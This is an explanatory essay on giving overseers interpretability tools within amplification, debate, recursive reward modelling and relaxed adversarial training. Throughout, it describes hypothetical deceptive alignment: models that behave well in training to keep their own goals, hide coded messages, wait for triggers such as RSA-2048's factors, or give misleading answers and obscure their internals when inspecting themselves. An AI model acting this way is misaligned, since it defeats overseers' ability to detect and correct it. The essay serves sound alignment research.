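# Giving overseers transparency tools in amplification, debate and adversarial training

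## Why would an overseer need to look inside the model?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Between 2016 and 2020, several people in the field, chiefly Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, proposed that whoever supervises a model during training should examine its internal workings as well as its answers. They added this inspection to amplification, debate and adversarial training, which are methods for supervising models more capable than their supervisors. Nobody has built most of these schemes as written, so the evidence comes from experiments that test one part at a time. The argument for inspection starts from a weakness in ordinary training.

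### Training by feedback

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers choose a way of scoring outputs, and an algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps that improve the score. In a game such as Go, the score comes from the rules. Most useful work has no such rules, so people provide the score by demonstrating the task or rating the model's attempts. Often a second model learns to predict their ratings and stands in for them. The overseer is the person, model or combination of the two that does this judging.

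*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that do not fit this arrangement, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task or follow enough of it to judge a model's work, and results that take years to arrive are too slow to learn from. Developers then tend to use a measurable substitute. User satisfaction, for example, is easy to measure and usually goes along with long-term benefit, but a model strongly optimized to raise it may manipulate users or keep up false appearances.

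The network security case shows that an overseer may learn little from seeing a model's outputs. Suppose the owner of a network rewards a defending agent whenever no attack seems to have happened. The agent can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them. The owner might read every bit that crosses the network and still not know which the agent did, because a harmful sequence of bits can look like any other. An overseer could penalize every action it does not understand, but then the model would have to give up some actions that work for reasons that are hard to discover.

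### A bad objective and a good objective badly learned

A model can end up working towards the wrong thing because its developers scored the wrong thing, such as satisfaction ratings instead of benefit. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that matches the developers' intentions. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model that pursues the chosen objective, when training might equally have produced one that pursues something else and happened to score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction with a particular kind of model in mind, one that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that rate highly on some internal objective. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser. No programmer specifies its objective; gradient descent keeps whichever one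 produced good scores.

Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the door or, just as competently, to the red objects. More tests with red doors would not reveal which it would do. A test with blue doors would, but the tester has to think of it first. They also note that whether a system is an optimiser at all depends on its internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour.

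The hardest case is one in which the model has an interest in passing the tests. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but its own objective is for corner B to be reached in as many episodes as possible. There are two episodes in training and three after it, and if the robot makes a wrong move in training, the developers change its objective to A. A robot that goes to B in the first episode therefore reaches it only once, while one that goes to A in both training episodes keeps its objective and reaches B three times. If the robot knows all this, it can better achieve its own objective by doing what the developers want until training ends.

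Three conditions must hold for this to happen. The model's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The model must understand, at least partly, that training is selecting for a particular objective and what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point, either because training ends or because it can do something about the threat itself. Hubinger and colleagues presented this in 2019 as hypothetical, and they distinguished whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely. But if a model does reach this state, further training may not fix it, because its real objective hardly affects its behavior in training and gradient descent therefore does little to change that objective.

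They considered selecting models by their internals but judged it infeasible, mainly because the transparency methods of the time were too limited. They also worried that the selection process would have to be better at finding problems than the model was at hiding them.

### What transparency tools could show

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input, so they are the natural place to look for what a model is doing at a given moment. A transparency tool, or interpretability tool, is any method that turns weights or activations into information an overseer can use. One of the simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a single property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Training a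 probe requires labelled examples of the property, so the overseer must know in advance what to look for.

Much of the work around 2018 concerned networks that classify images. The best-known technique was feature visualisation, which looks for the input that a given neuron responds to most strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes this as an optimisation problem: find x* = arg maxₓ a(θ, x), where x is an image, θ stands for the network's weights and a is the activation of the chosen neuron. The researcher keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, roughly the reverse of training. The result is a synthetic picture of what the neuron detects. In Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), such pictures from the image model GoogLeNet show detectors for edges in the early layers, then for textures and patterns, and later for parts of objects.

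Researchers then connected such detectors to the network's final classification. The interface in Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) could show a user that a network had detected a floppy ear and how much the ear raised the probability of the label "labrador retriever". By 2020, Chris Olah and others had begun to trace what they called circuits in image models, small groups of neurons and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies feed into a detector for cars.

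The early transparency tools were real progress but fell far short of what an overseer would need. A person can point to a floppy ear in a picture but not to an intention to behave differently after training, and the tools had no obvious way to display such an intention. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large dictionary of features, were applied to language models only later.

### Amplification, debate and adversarial training

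The methods to which Christiano and Hubinger wanted to add such tools can all work without them.

In amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from the model being trained. The person splits a question into easier subquestions, the model answers those, and the person combines the results. The person and the model M together form the overseer, Amp(M). M then learns to produce Amp(M)'s answers on its own, the person uses the improved M as an assistant, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned to solve them almost as fast as it did when trained directly on correct answers. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-written program replaced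 the person, so the experiments did not test whether people can break up real tasks this way.

In debate, two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and only the winner gets the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In its example, the models are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination, because each debater has a motive to raise the point that defeats the other's case.

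They backed this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who can only check a proposed answer can handle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which includes perfect play in many board games. In a first experiment, two agents argued over handwritten digits before a classifier that saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Results with language have been mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not make judges more accurate on questions about short stories. A 2023 experiment with the same questions found that it did. Its judges could not read the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate.

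Adversarial training aims to remove rare failures. An adversary, human or machine, searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and the developers train the model on what the adversary finds. But the search may stop too soon. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the model would eventually fail in the world on inputs that no feasible search could have found. Hubinger and colleagues argued that, to rule out every wrong objective simpler than the right one, the adversary needs situations that distinguish each of them from the right objective. This becomes exponentially harder as the right objective gets more complex.

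### The informed oversight problem

Amplification and debate both make the overseer stronger, but some bad actions are still easier to carry out than to detect. Christiano argued in 2016 that even a strong overseer would need to inspect the model, and called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains it with a system that writes novels. The system may be much less intelligent than the person who judges it, but it can still copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Unless the judge happens to have the original at hand, they will take the book for new work.

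Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalises the problem with a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of the action's true value, U(y). Maximising the reward amounts to maximising the true value only if B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict where B's estimate is wrong. This is hard to guarantee even when B is more capable, because A may have reached y through reasoning that B never does. Suppose A solves a Sudoku that has many possible solutions and outputs half of the grid. B can also solve the puzzle, but it will probably find a different solution, so it cannot tell whether A's half belongs to any valid one.

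A could clear up the Sudoku case by showing the rest of its solution, but other cases are harder to resolve. If A produces pictures of cats and may be hiding coded messages in them, decoding a message is a short proof that a picture contains one, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none, so B has to give all the pictures the same score.

Christiano suggested having the system produce a report along with each action. For the novel, the report might list the books it borrows from. Taylor and colleagues thought it unclear what form such reports should take if they are to cover plagiarism, hidden messages and offences nobody has thought of yet. Incentives are also a problem. Suppose the agent's reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for an informative report. Saunders pointed out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that whenever an honest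 report would lower the rating, the agent does better to withhold it, or to choose actions that are easy to explain over actions that are good.

Saunders proposed that the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, but using all earlier explanations, and reward explanations only for new information. The agent would then earn a good rating for a trick only once, along with a bonus for exposing it. In theory, this removes the agent's incentive to hide tricks. It does not help with tricks that the agent can perform before it can explain them, and Saunders acknowledged that during that period nobody could tell that the agent was misaligned.

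If an overseer, B, can inspect an agent, A, it does not have to rely on A's own report. B can use everything that A used if it can follow A's thought process as well as its action. But B then has to understand how A's thinking works, and Arbital lists this as a drawback because a general solution should not depend on the details of A's design. In Christiano's example, an agent that looks things up while it paints leaves a record, so the overseer can check which artworks it consulted. If the agent has instead absorbed those artworks into its weights, there is no such record, and the overseer would need new techniques to get at them. Christiano was not sure that any general method existed for giving an overseer enough insight.

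### Where an inspector could look

By February 2018 Christiano had a more hopeful argument, which came from the separate question of how to ensure that a model never fails catastrophically, even on rare inputs. He distinguished two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, the model encounters something new, doesn't know how to handle it, and behaves erratically or is exploited by an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the model competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He did not think it necessary, or even possible, to eliminate every benign failure. Malign failures worried him more and seemed to him easier to find.

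Gradient descent improves a part of the network only insofar as that part affects the score on training inputs, so a part that does nothing or almost nothing in training cannot become good at anything. A malign failure requires competence, so the machinery behind it must have been running during training, where it produced good behaviour. In some sense, the model must have been checking all along whether the conditions for behaving otherwise had arrived. An overseer can therefore look for this machinery by watching the network work on its training data, without having to imagine every strange situation the model might one day meet.

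Christiano illustrated this with an admittedly weird story in which aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans faithfully solve whatever problem they are given, especially after a few generations of removing everyone who did not. If they could look inside a human's head, they might find that the person was doing mathematics only to avoid being killed, and was watching for a chance to escape.

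The argument allows for models that do clever things outside their training data, as a very capable system probably could. Skills can carry over to new situations, as long as the parts of the model that hold them did some work in training. A more serious weakness is that the model's check for an opportunity might not be a separate thing that an inspector could spot. I think the parable avoids this problem only because human motives are familiar.

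A model that weighs consequences on every input would use the same reasoning to be helpful in training and to do something else once the facts changed. The overseer would have to identify the goal of that reasoning, which is much harder than detecting that it happened. Christiano called the discussion extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

He also thought that an overseer probably needs to be much smarter than a model to understand its thoughts, and he looked to amplification to keep the overseer ahead. Once the overseer understands a failure, developers can use adversarial training to act on it, constructing data that brings the failure out and training the model on that data. He warned, though, that repeating this might remove only the failures the tools could detect. Transparency could also help the adversary by pointing it towards likely failures.

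In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) combined these parts into complete schemes and assessed whether each would address both outer and inner alignment and be practical for a developer to use. One scheme has the amplified overseer inspect the model at intervals, another trains the model directly on the overseer's verdict, and a third gives transparency tools to debaters. Hubinger selected these particular versions for analysis and cautioned that the people who first proposed the underlying methods would not necessarily endorse them.

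## How would an amplified overseer inspect the model it helps to train?

Of the schemes Hubinger compared, imitative amplification with intermittent oversight is the simplest in which a model helps to inspect itself. The model M learns to copy the answers of Amp(M), which is a person working with M's help. At intervals, Amp(M) also looks inside M for signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour.

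### The training loop

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, uses the example of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person can estimate the answer from Denmark's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. The person asks M for each figure and combines the replies. The developers then train M to give the same final answer when it sees only the original question.

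At first M answers at random, so Amp(M) is in effect the person working alone, and M learns the answers the person can give unaided. The person can then leave those questions to M and attempt slightly harder ones, which M learns in turn. Christiano and colleagues describe M as chasing a moving target, because Amp(M) stays modestly smarter than M and improves whenever M does. They also train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how the person would combine the replies. This model generates M's training data, so the person does not have to take part every time.

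The gains can compound quickly. If every question splits into three and M copies its target perfectly each round, M does the work of one person after the first round. After the second, it does the work of four people, a person with three assistants. After the third, each assistant has three assistants of their own, which makes 13 people. After ten rounds, the tree has 29,524 people.

If the rounds went on forever, M would eventually stop changing when amplified, so that M = Amp(M). Christiano described this limit in 2016 and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a person who answers questions by consulting a perfect imitation of themselves, who can consult another, and so on. He considered it his best precise definition of someone's "enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had plenty of problems. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Any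 real model only approximates it, and each imitation in the model's tree inherits the errors of the imitations below it.

HCH matters because it describes what the developers are training towards. Everyone in the tree is human, so the developers can choose and instruct these people and reason about what they would do together. Critics were less sure that this makes the tree safe. One pointed out that society is also made up of many humans and often does things no sensible individual would have chosen. Another worry was that a misleading argument or a blackmail threat could corrupt one person in the tree, who would then pass it on to the others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a similar weakness in a trained M, where one bad answer to a subquestion could "infect" the rest of the tree.

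Hubinger thought that careful instructions could deal with most of these dangers, and that the more likely result was a tree too restricted to compete with other AI systems. For example, a tree whose members may answer only simple arithmetic questions would be safe but barely useful. Hubinger also noted that even without such limits, a tree of people might fail at problems that require sudden insight and cannot be broken into parts.

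But even a perfectly safe HCH would not make M safe. The tree exists only to produce training data, and Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to discard the tree's structure and perhaps learn shortcuts for solving a problem as a whole. Someone could read every subquestion in the tree and still not know how M reaches its answers. M could give good answers because it is deceptively aligned, so the developers have to inspect its internals.

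### Inspection at each change of target

The developers can keep M's training target fixed for a while by freezing a copy of M and training the live M to imitate a person who has the frozen copy's help. Later they replace the frozen copy with a newer one, which changes the target. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer inspects M each time this happens. The person studies M with transparency tools and tries inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In principle, they can divide this job into smaller questions for the helper, as they would any other task. For example, they can ask what one group of neurons does, which inputs activate it and whether its effect on the output matches its apparent purpose.

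If the overseer finds a problem, the developers can fix it or give up on the approach. Intermittent oversight differs from relaxed adversarial training in that the developers do not use the overseer's verdict as a training signal for M.

Christiano hoped amplification would keep the overseer ahead of M, but it guarantees only that the overseer at each inspection is at least as strong as every target M has imitated so far. This is because those targets relied on copies of M that were no better than the one now helping the overseer.

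The overseer is not necessarily stronger than M. Amp(M) might reach an answer through a hundred separate calls to its helper, while M has to produce it in one attempt. M must therefore compress the work into a more efficient form, which Hubinger considered necessary to keep the method's computing requirements practical. A model that finds a better way to do its target's work may become more capable than the target, and possibly than the overseer.

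The developers could try to widen the overseer's lead by giving the person more time and more copies of M. Christiano saw a problem with this too, because imitation works badly once Amp(M) can do things that a network of M's size cannot copy. M's closest imitation of a very sophisticated answer may not be a good answer. One suggestion was that the overseer simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and return to easier material whenever M stops learning.

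A lead in general ability might not be enough in any case. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports an experiment in which researchers trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The experiment tested a game-playing program, not an overseer with transparency tools. The adversary also trained specifically to beat KataGo, and a model under occasional inspection would normally get no such practice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger system is safe from a weaker one.

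Hubinger therefore stressed that inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it begins, because a model that is already deceptive may start to disguise its own workings. Early in training, M is too weak to be much help, so the person has to understand it with the tools alone, which should be easier while M is simple. Hubinger also suggested checking for a property that rules out deception and is easier to verify. His main candidate was myopia, which means choosing each output by a fixed standard rather than by its consequences.

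Hubinger and a critic disagreed about how bad it would be to catch deception late. Hubinger argued that anyone who has to work out whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost. The critic thought this was probably false unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, and proposed training an overseer directly to detect deception. The overseer would find its own way of reading the model instead of being restricted to tools designed by people. It would need deceptive models, or good imitations of them, to practise on.

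The inspection can also fail by being too strict. If training does not naturally produce models that the overseer can understand, no version will pass and the developers will have nothing to deploy.

### When the model helps to inspect itself

M is part of the overseer that judges it, so if M has goals of its own, it has a reason to give a reassuring answer when the person asks what a group of neurons does. Hubinger, working at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, called this the recursion problem. A good set of tools might reveal deception to an honest helper but be useless when the helper wants to hide what they reveal.

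Part of his answer was that the inspection only has to work on models that training might actually pass through, not on every model that could exist. A thoroughly deceptive M can be allowed to defeat the overseer, as long as earlier inspections prevent training from ever producing it. The person can also get help from an older version of M that the developers already trust.

Suppose the developers trust version Mᵢ. Let r be the smallest number of further training steps after which a newer version could deceive Amp(Mᵢ). The developers stop training at step i + r − 1, and Amp(Mᵢ) searches versions Mᵢ₊₁ to Mᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁ for the first one that behaves unacceptably. If it finds one, the developers go back to the version just before it and retrain in a way that avoids the fault. If it finds none, the newest version can become the trusted helper for the next stretch of training.

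A binary search keeps the number of inspections low. Say the developers have saved 1,024 checkpoints since the trusted version, and the overseer finds a fault in the last one. It then inspects checkpoint 512. If the fault is already there, the overseer inspects checkpoint 256 next, and otherwise 768. Each inspection halves the number of checkpoints where the fault could have started. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten inspections after the first will find the checkpoint where the fault started, while going through them in order might take more than a thousand.

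This works only if a fault persists once it has appeared. A fault that emerged at checkpoint 300 and disappeared by 500 would not show up in the last checkpoint, so the overseer would have no reason to search. That is harmless if the fault is gone, but the overseer would see the same clean result if M had learned to hide it. Hubinger's limit r excludes this case by definition, because it covers only versions that cannot yet deceive the overseer. But the developers would have to estimate r, and a clean inspection would not reveal that they had set it too high.

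M gets no training signal from the inspection, but developers who retrain it after each failure still select for versions that pass. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that some pressure to fool a tool leaks in whenever developers use it to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. It compares this to researchers tuning their models to the same test until the scores mean little. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing and that every retrained model is faulty. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 64%. So the developers need to understand why a version failed and change their training accordingly, rather than just try again.

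### Versions that turn deceptive together

A reader of Hubinger's overview raised a problem with relying on an earlier version of M. Suppose M at stage t suddenly realises that its goals differ from the person's and decides to hide this. The person asks the version from stage t − 1 to help examine it. Because the two versions are nearly identical, the inspection may lead a helper that was honest at the start to the same realisation and the same decision.

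Hubinger agreed that this was a real problem, but he thought something was already wrong with M before the realisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which he co-wrote, calls this condition suboptimality alignment, meaning that a model behaves well only because it has failed to reason something through or lacks some piece of information. The overseer would therefore have to establish both that M is not deceptive now and that it would not become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Hubinger conceded that this could be quite difficult. He hoped the check for myopia would help here too, since a myopic model should never conclude that deception is a good strategy.

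The reply gives the overseer something to look for before any deception starts, but it does not make the previous version a safe helper. If M had the wrong goals at stage t, it probably had them at stage t − 1 as well. The person needs a helper from before those goals formed, which may be much further back than the first sign of concealment. But the older the helper, the weaker it is, and the more likely it is that the current M can deceive it. At some points in training, there may be no version that is both honest and capable enough to be useful.

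### Training for approval instead of imitation

M can also learn through approval-based amplification, in which M proposes an answer, the overseer Amp(M) rates it, and the developers train M to earn high ratings. People can often recognise good ideas they would never have had, so M may learn to give answers that no person in an HCH tree would have given. Christiano and the research organisation Ought moved from imitation towards approval, and Saunders noted that approval made experiments with human participants easier to run.

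Hubinger expected approval to make inspection harder. Under imitation, M's score depends on how close its answer is to Amp(M)'s, so being persuasive doesn't improve a wrong answer's score. Under approval, a persuasive wrong answer can score better than a correct one that is dull or hard to follow. Gradient descent will then strengthen whatever part of M is good at finding persuasive answers. If the rating also depends on M's internals, M would lose points if an inspector found that part, so it scores best when the part is both effective and hard to recognise. The result could be a model that deceives more, withholds facts from the person during an inspection and has more obscure internals.

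M has the strongest incentive to obscure its internals in the version Hubinger analysed, which trains M on the overseer's judgement of them. With only occasional inspections, M would still learn to please the person but would get no direct reward for being hard to read. Hubinger also allowed that training on approval might work out better than training on imitation, because a model that learns to give people useful information could help more with an inspection than one that only copies them.

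Approval also makes it harder to say what the developers are training towards. The limiting tree now has a model between each person and the next, and each model is trained to maximise the approval of the part of the tree below it. The developers could in theory get HCH back by having people rate an answer by how close it is to what they would have said themselves. Hubinger doubted this would work, because seeing M's answer could change a person's mind about what they would have said.

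Imitation does not avoid these problems entirely. Some questions may be impossible to answer without searching through many candidate answers for the one that looks best. If the people in an HCH tree search this way, they may also choose an answer that appeals to them for the wrong reasons.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk that a main system will exploit the helper that developers use to train or check it, and its ratings agree with Hubinger's argument. For imitative amplification, the main system's incentive to exploit the helper is low, but its ability is high because M has information about the weaknesses of a helper that closely resembles it. For methods such as recursive reward modelling and debate, the incentive is high and the ability is medium. The overall risk is medium for imitative amplification and high for the others. FAR.AI presented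 these ratings as subjective judgements, and they do not add experimental evidence to the argument.

### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, a second model stands in for people's ratings during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes training a series of agents to help people judge work that is hard to judge unaided, such as a whole novel. The developers first train an agent A₁ on a task that people can judge without help. A₁ then helps people judge A₂, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps them judge Aₖ. For the novel, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop.

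One of the listed forms of help is interpreting Aₖ's internals. The helper can be a separate agent with a narrower job than the agent it examines, so a model need not inspect itself. But the proposal also allows all the agents to share weights or be copies of one agent, and in those cases the recursion problem returns.

Inspection was optional in this plan. The basic method required people to judge only an agent's result. They could also give feedback on how the agent had reached it, but the agenda warned that this might be hard if the agent was not very interpretable. It also warned that the person has to divide the evaluation into parts that cover everything that matters, because the agent may optimise anything left out in any direction, including a harmful one. For example, someone who checked only plot, grammar and characters would not notice if an agent wrote excellent novels for the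 wrong reasons. One proposed remedy was to have one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the first had missed.

It was an open question whether errors build up along the series. If a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent, the final agent could be badly wrong even though each step looked reasonable. If the developers can keep the mistakes within bounds, the argument works like mathematical induction, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another, so all of them are aligned. The agenda suggested using several helpers at once, or training agents to look for and correct such mistakes, and left the question of whether either would be enough to experiments.

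Hubinger treated the method as another kind of amplification, in which Amp(M) supplies the judgements and M learns to maximise the resulting reward. His version adds relaxed adversarial training, although he noted that intermittent oversight would also fit. The reward can cover a long series of actions, so M may learn plans whose early steps look unhelpful by themselves. This makes the method more powerful than approving single answers, but it makes myopia harder to verify. If the models in the tree develop different goals for the final result, they might compete to control it, which would make the tree less safe and less useful.

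### When a person inspects alone

In four of Hubinger's proposals, the person uses transparency tools without the model's help, so there is no recursion problem from having the model assess itself. But the person's abilities stay roughly the same while the model's grow, and most of these proposals compensate by restricting what the model is or does.

The least restrictive proposal is to train agents in an environment that rewards cooperation and honesty, perhaps a far more complex version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, and then have people check the finished agent with transparency tools and adversarial tests. Chris Olah compared this check to a "mulligan", a second attempt in golf, because the developers can discard a bad model and start again. Hubinger thought the check might well catch an agent that had learned a simple substitute for the intended goal. He did not expect it to catch an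 agent that was trying to deceive its inspectors, and thought that would probably require checks during training.

Microscope AI avoids building an agent. Developers train a model only to predict data, then people use transparency tools to find out what it has learned and make the decisions themselves. The tools also have to confirm that the model is not performing any optimisation itself. It is unclear whether prediction can be separated from optimisation in this way. A critic gave the example of predicting Apple's share price on the day it reveals a new iPhone. A sufficiently good prediction might require the model to work out whether Apple's engineers could have overcome some technical problem, and it might do that by searching for a solution itself. Even if the inspection works, a person has to be involved in every decision, so the approach suits a few important choices much better than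 many small ones.

In STEM AI, the developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use the tools to check that it reasons about nothing else. A model that has little information about people should be worse at deceiving them. It might still create other models that reason about the outside world. It also couldn't help align later systems, because that work requires reasoning about people.

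Narrow reward modelling confines an agent to a single area and trains it to halt when it meets a situation too different from its training. A person uses transparency tools to inspect both the agent and the model that predicts human judgements, and gives feedback on what the tools show. This feedback goes directly into training, as in relaxed adversarial training, but the inspection depends on what one person can understand without amplification.

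## How does relaxed adversarial training work?

Relaxed adversarial training makes the overseer's inspection part of training. The amplified overseer, Amp(M), looks for situations in which M would behave unacceptably, including situations nobody can reproduce, and the developers penalise M for that behaviour. Christiano proposed the idea, and Hubinger developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

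The penalty enforces only a minimum standard, which Christiano called acceptability. He wanted it to be low enough that meeting it every time would not make a hard task much harder, but high enough that developers could be happy with any model that always met it and did its task well on average. Deceiving the overseer is unacceptable under this standard, but making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful is acceptable.

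Developers could include acceptability in M's ordinary score, and Hubinger expected any safe system to do something like this. But a good score in training shows only that M behaves acceptably on average, on inputs like those it has already seen.

### Inputs that an adversary cannot produce

In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has to produce an actual input on which M misbehaves. Christiano gave an example in which it can't. Suppose M behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had found those factors when Hubinger wrote in 2019.

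M can check for the factors of a large number with a single multiplication. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error. With a 617-digit number, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no one could find the factors. An adversary could read M's weights, understand perfectly that the factors trigger misbehavior, and still be unable to produce them, so M would pass every test. Somebody would probably publish the factors one day, and M would misbehave when it came across them.

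The example is contrived, but Hubinger argued that the same thing can happen with any condition that M can recognise more easily than an adversary can produce. The date is a more ordinary case. If M learned from web text up to a certain day, anything written later is a sign that training is over. An adversary can put a future date in an input, but it cannot write that day's real news.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

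Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's task so that it only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing an actual input. The overseer then uses transparency tools to judge what M would do in that situation. Such a description is a pseudo-input. Formally, it is a condition α that is either true or false of any input x, so it describes a class of inputs.

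Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It should still be easy enough for M never to behave unacceptably on any of them, and if M does behave unacceptably on some, the adversary should be able to find one easily. These requirements conflict, because allowing the adversary more kinds of description makes its search easier but also makes it harder for M to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. The adversary can fairly use a description such as "an input that contains X", but not "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone". Even the safest model would fail on the second description, because it assumes the failure it is supposed to test for.

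Formal verification, in which a computer proves that no input makes a program fail, helps show why a relaxed search could help. The most direct proof checks every input, but a program that reads just 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible inputs. Verifiers can sometimes find a much shorter proof by allowing values between yes and no, such as 0.5, because a quick calculation may then cover the whole range at once. Christiano saw this as giving the adversary extra attacks. If even this stronger adversary fails, the program is safe on all real inputs. But the adversary may succeed only by using a value such as 0.5 that no real input contains, in which case the developers could reject a safe program.

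Pseudo-inputs carry the same risk, because a description may fit no real input. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 has factors, so an input containing them is possible. Hubinger contrasted this with a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2019 nobody had a proof or could show that one existed. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Anthropic's AI model Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, produced one in November 2026. A model with that trigger could have passed every test in 2019 and misbehaved seven years later.

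One reader suggested requiring the adversary to prove that a matching input exists. But M could then wait for something that almost certainly exists although nobody has proved it. One example is a text for which the hash function SHA-512, which turns any text into 512 bits, outputs only zeros.

Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come true when M is in use, rather than sorting descriptions into allowed and forbidden ones. The adversary can then propose almost any description, because one that no real input fits has a probability close to zero and hardly affects the penalty.

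### The penalty

Amp(M), the person working with M's help, has three roles.

| Role | What Amp(M) does |
|---|---|
| Adversary, Adv(M) | Proposes a pseudo-input α on which M is likely to behave unacceptably |
| Checker, C(M, x) | Judges whether M's behaviour on an input x is unacceptable |
| Probability estimator, P_M | Estimates how likely α is to hold in deployment, and how likely M is to behave unacceptably if it does |

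The penalty multiplies the two estimates:

penalty = P_M(α holds in deployment) × P_M(M is unacceptable, given α)

The adversary's task is to find the α that maximises this product. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it is choosing between two pseudo-inputs. One describes legal questions in a rare dialect, which make up one in a thousand of the inputs M will receive. M would behave unacceptably on 90% of them, so the product is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The other describes requests to summarise a long document, which make up one in ten of the inputs. M would behave unacceptably on 2% of them, so the product is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The adversary should choose the summary requests because they account for more than twice as many failures, even though M's failure rate is much higher on the legal questions.

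The developers add the penalty to M's training objective. In the imitation-based version, M learns to copy Amp(M)'s answers while the penalty discourages internal workings that worry the overseer.

The meaning of some of these probabilities is unclear. What M would do with a particular input is a matter of calculation, not chance, and ordinary probability theory has no rule for assigning odds to an unfinished calculation. Hubinger suggested instead asking Amp(M) for the break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if α holds and M behaves unacceptably, with a full refund if α does not hold. If that price is 90 cents, the estimate is 0.9.

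Even with perfect estimates, each product is only a lower bound on the true risk. By the rules of probability,

P(α) × P(failure, given α) = P(α and failure) ≤ P(failure)

The product therefore counts only the failures that occur when α holds. If no input is both a legal question in the rare dialect and a request for a summary, the true risk is at least 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0029, but the penalty is 0.002. If the adversary found only the legal questions, the penalty would be 0.0009. If it found neither, the penalty could be close to zero. A weak adversary therefore makes a model look safe, and developers couldn't tell from the penalty alone that the adversary was weak.

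The adversary could close the gap by proposing "an input on which M behaves unacceptably". Every failure fits that description, so the penalty becomes P_M's estimate of the total risk. But P_M would then have to estimate that risk without any help from the adversary.

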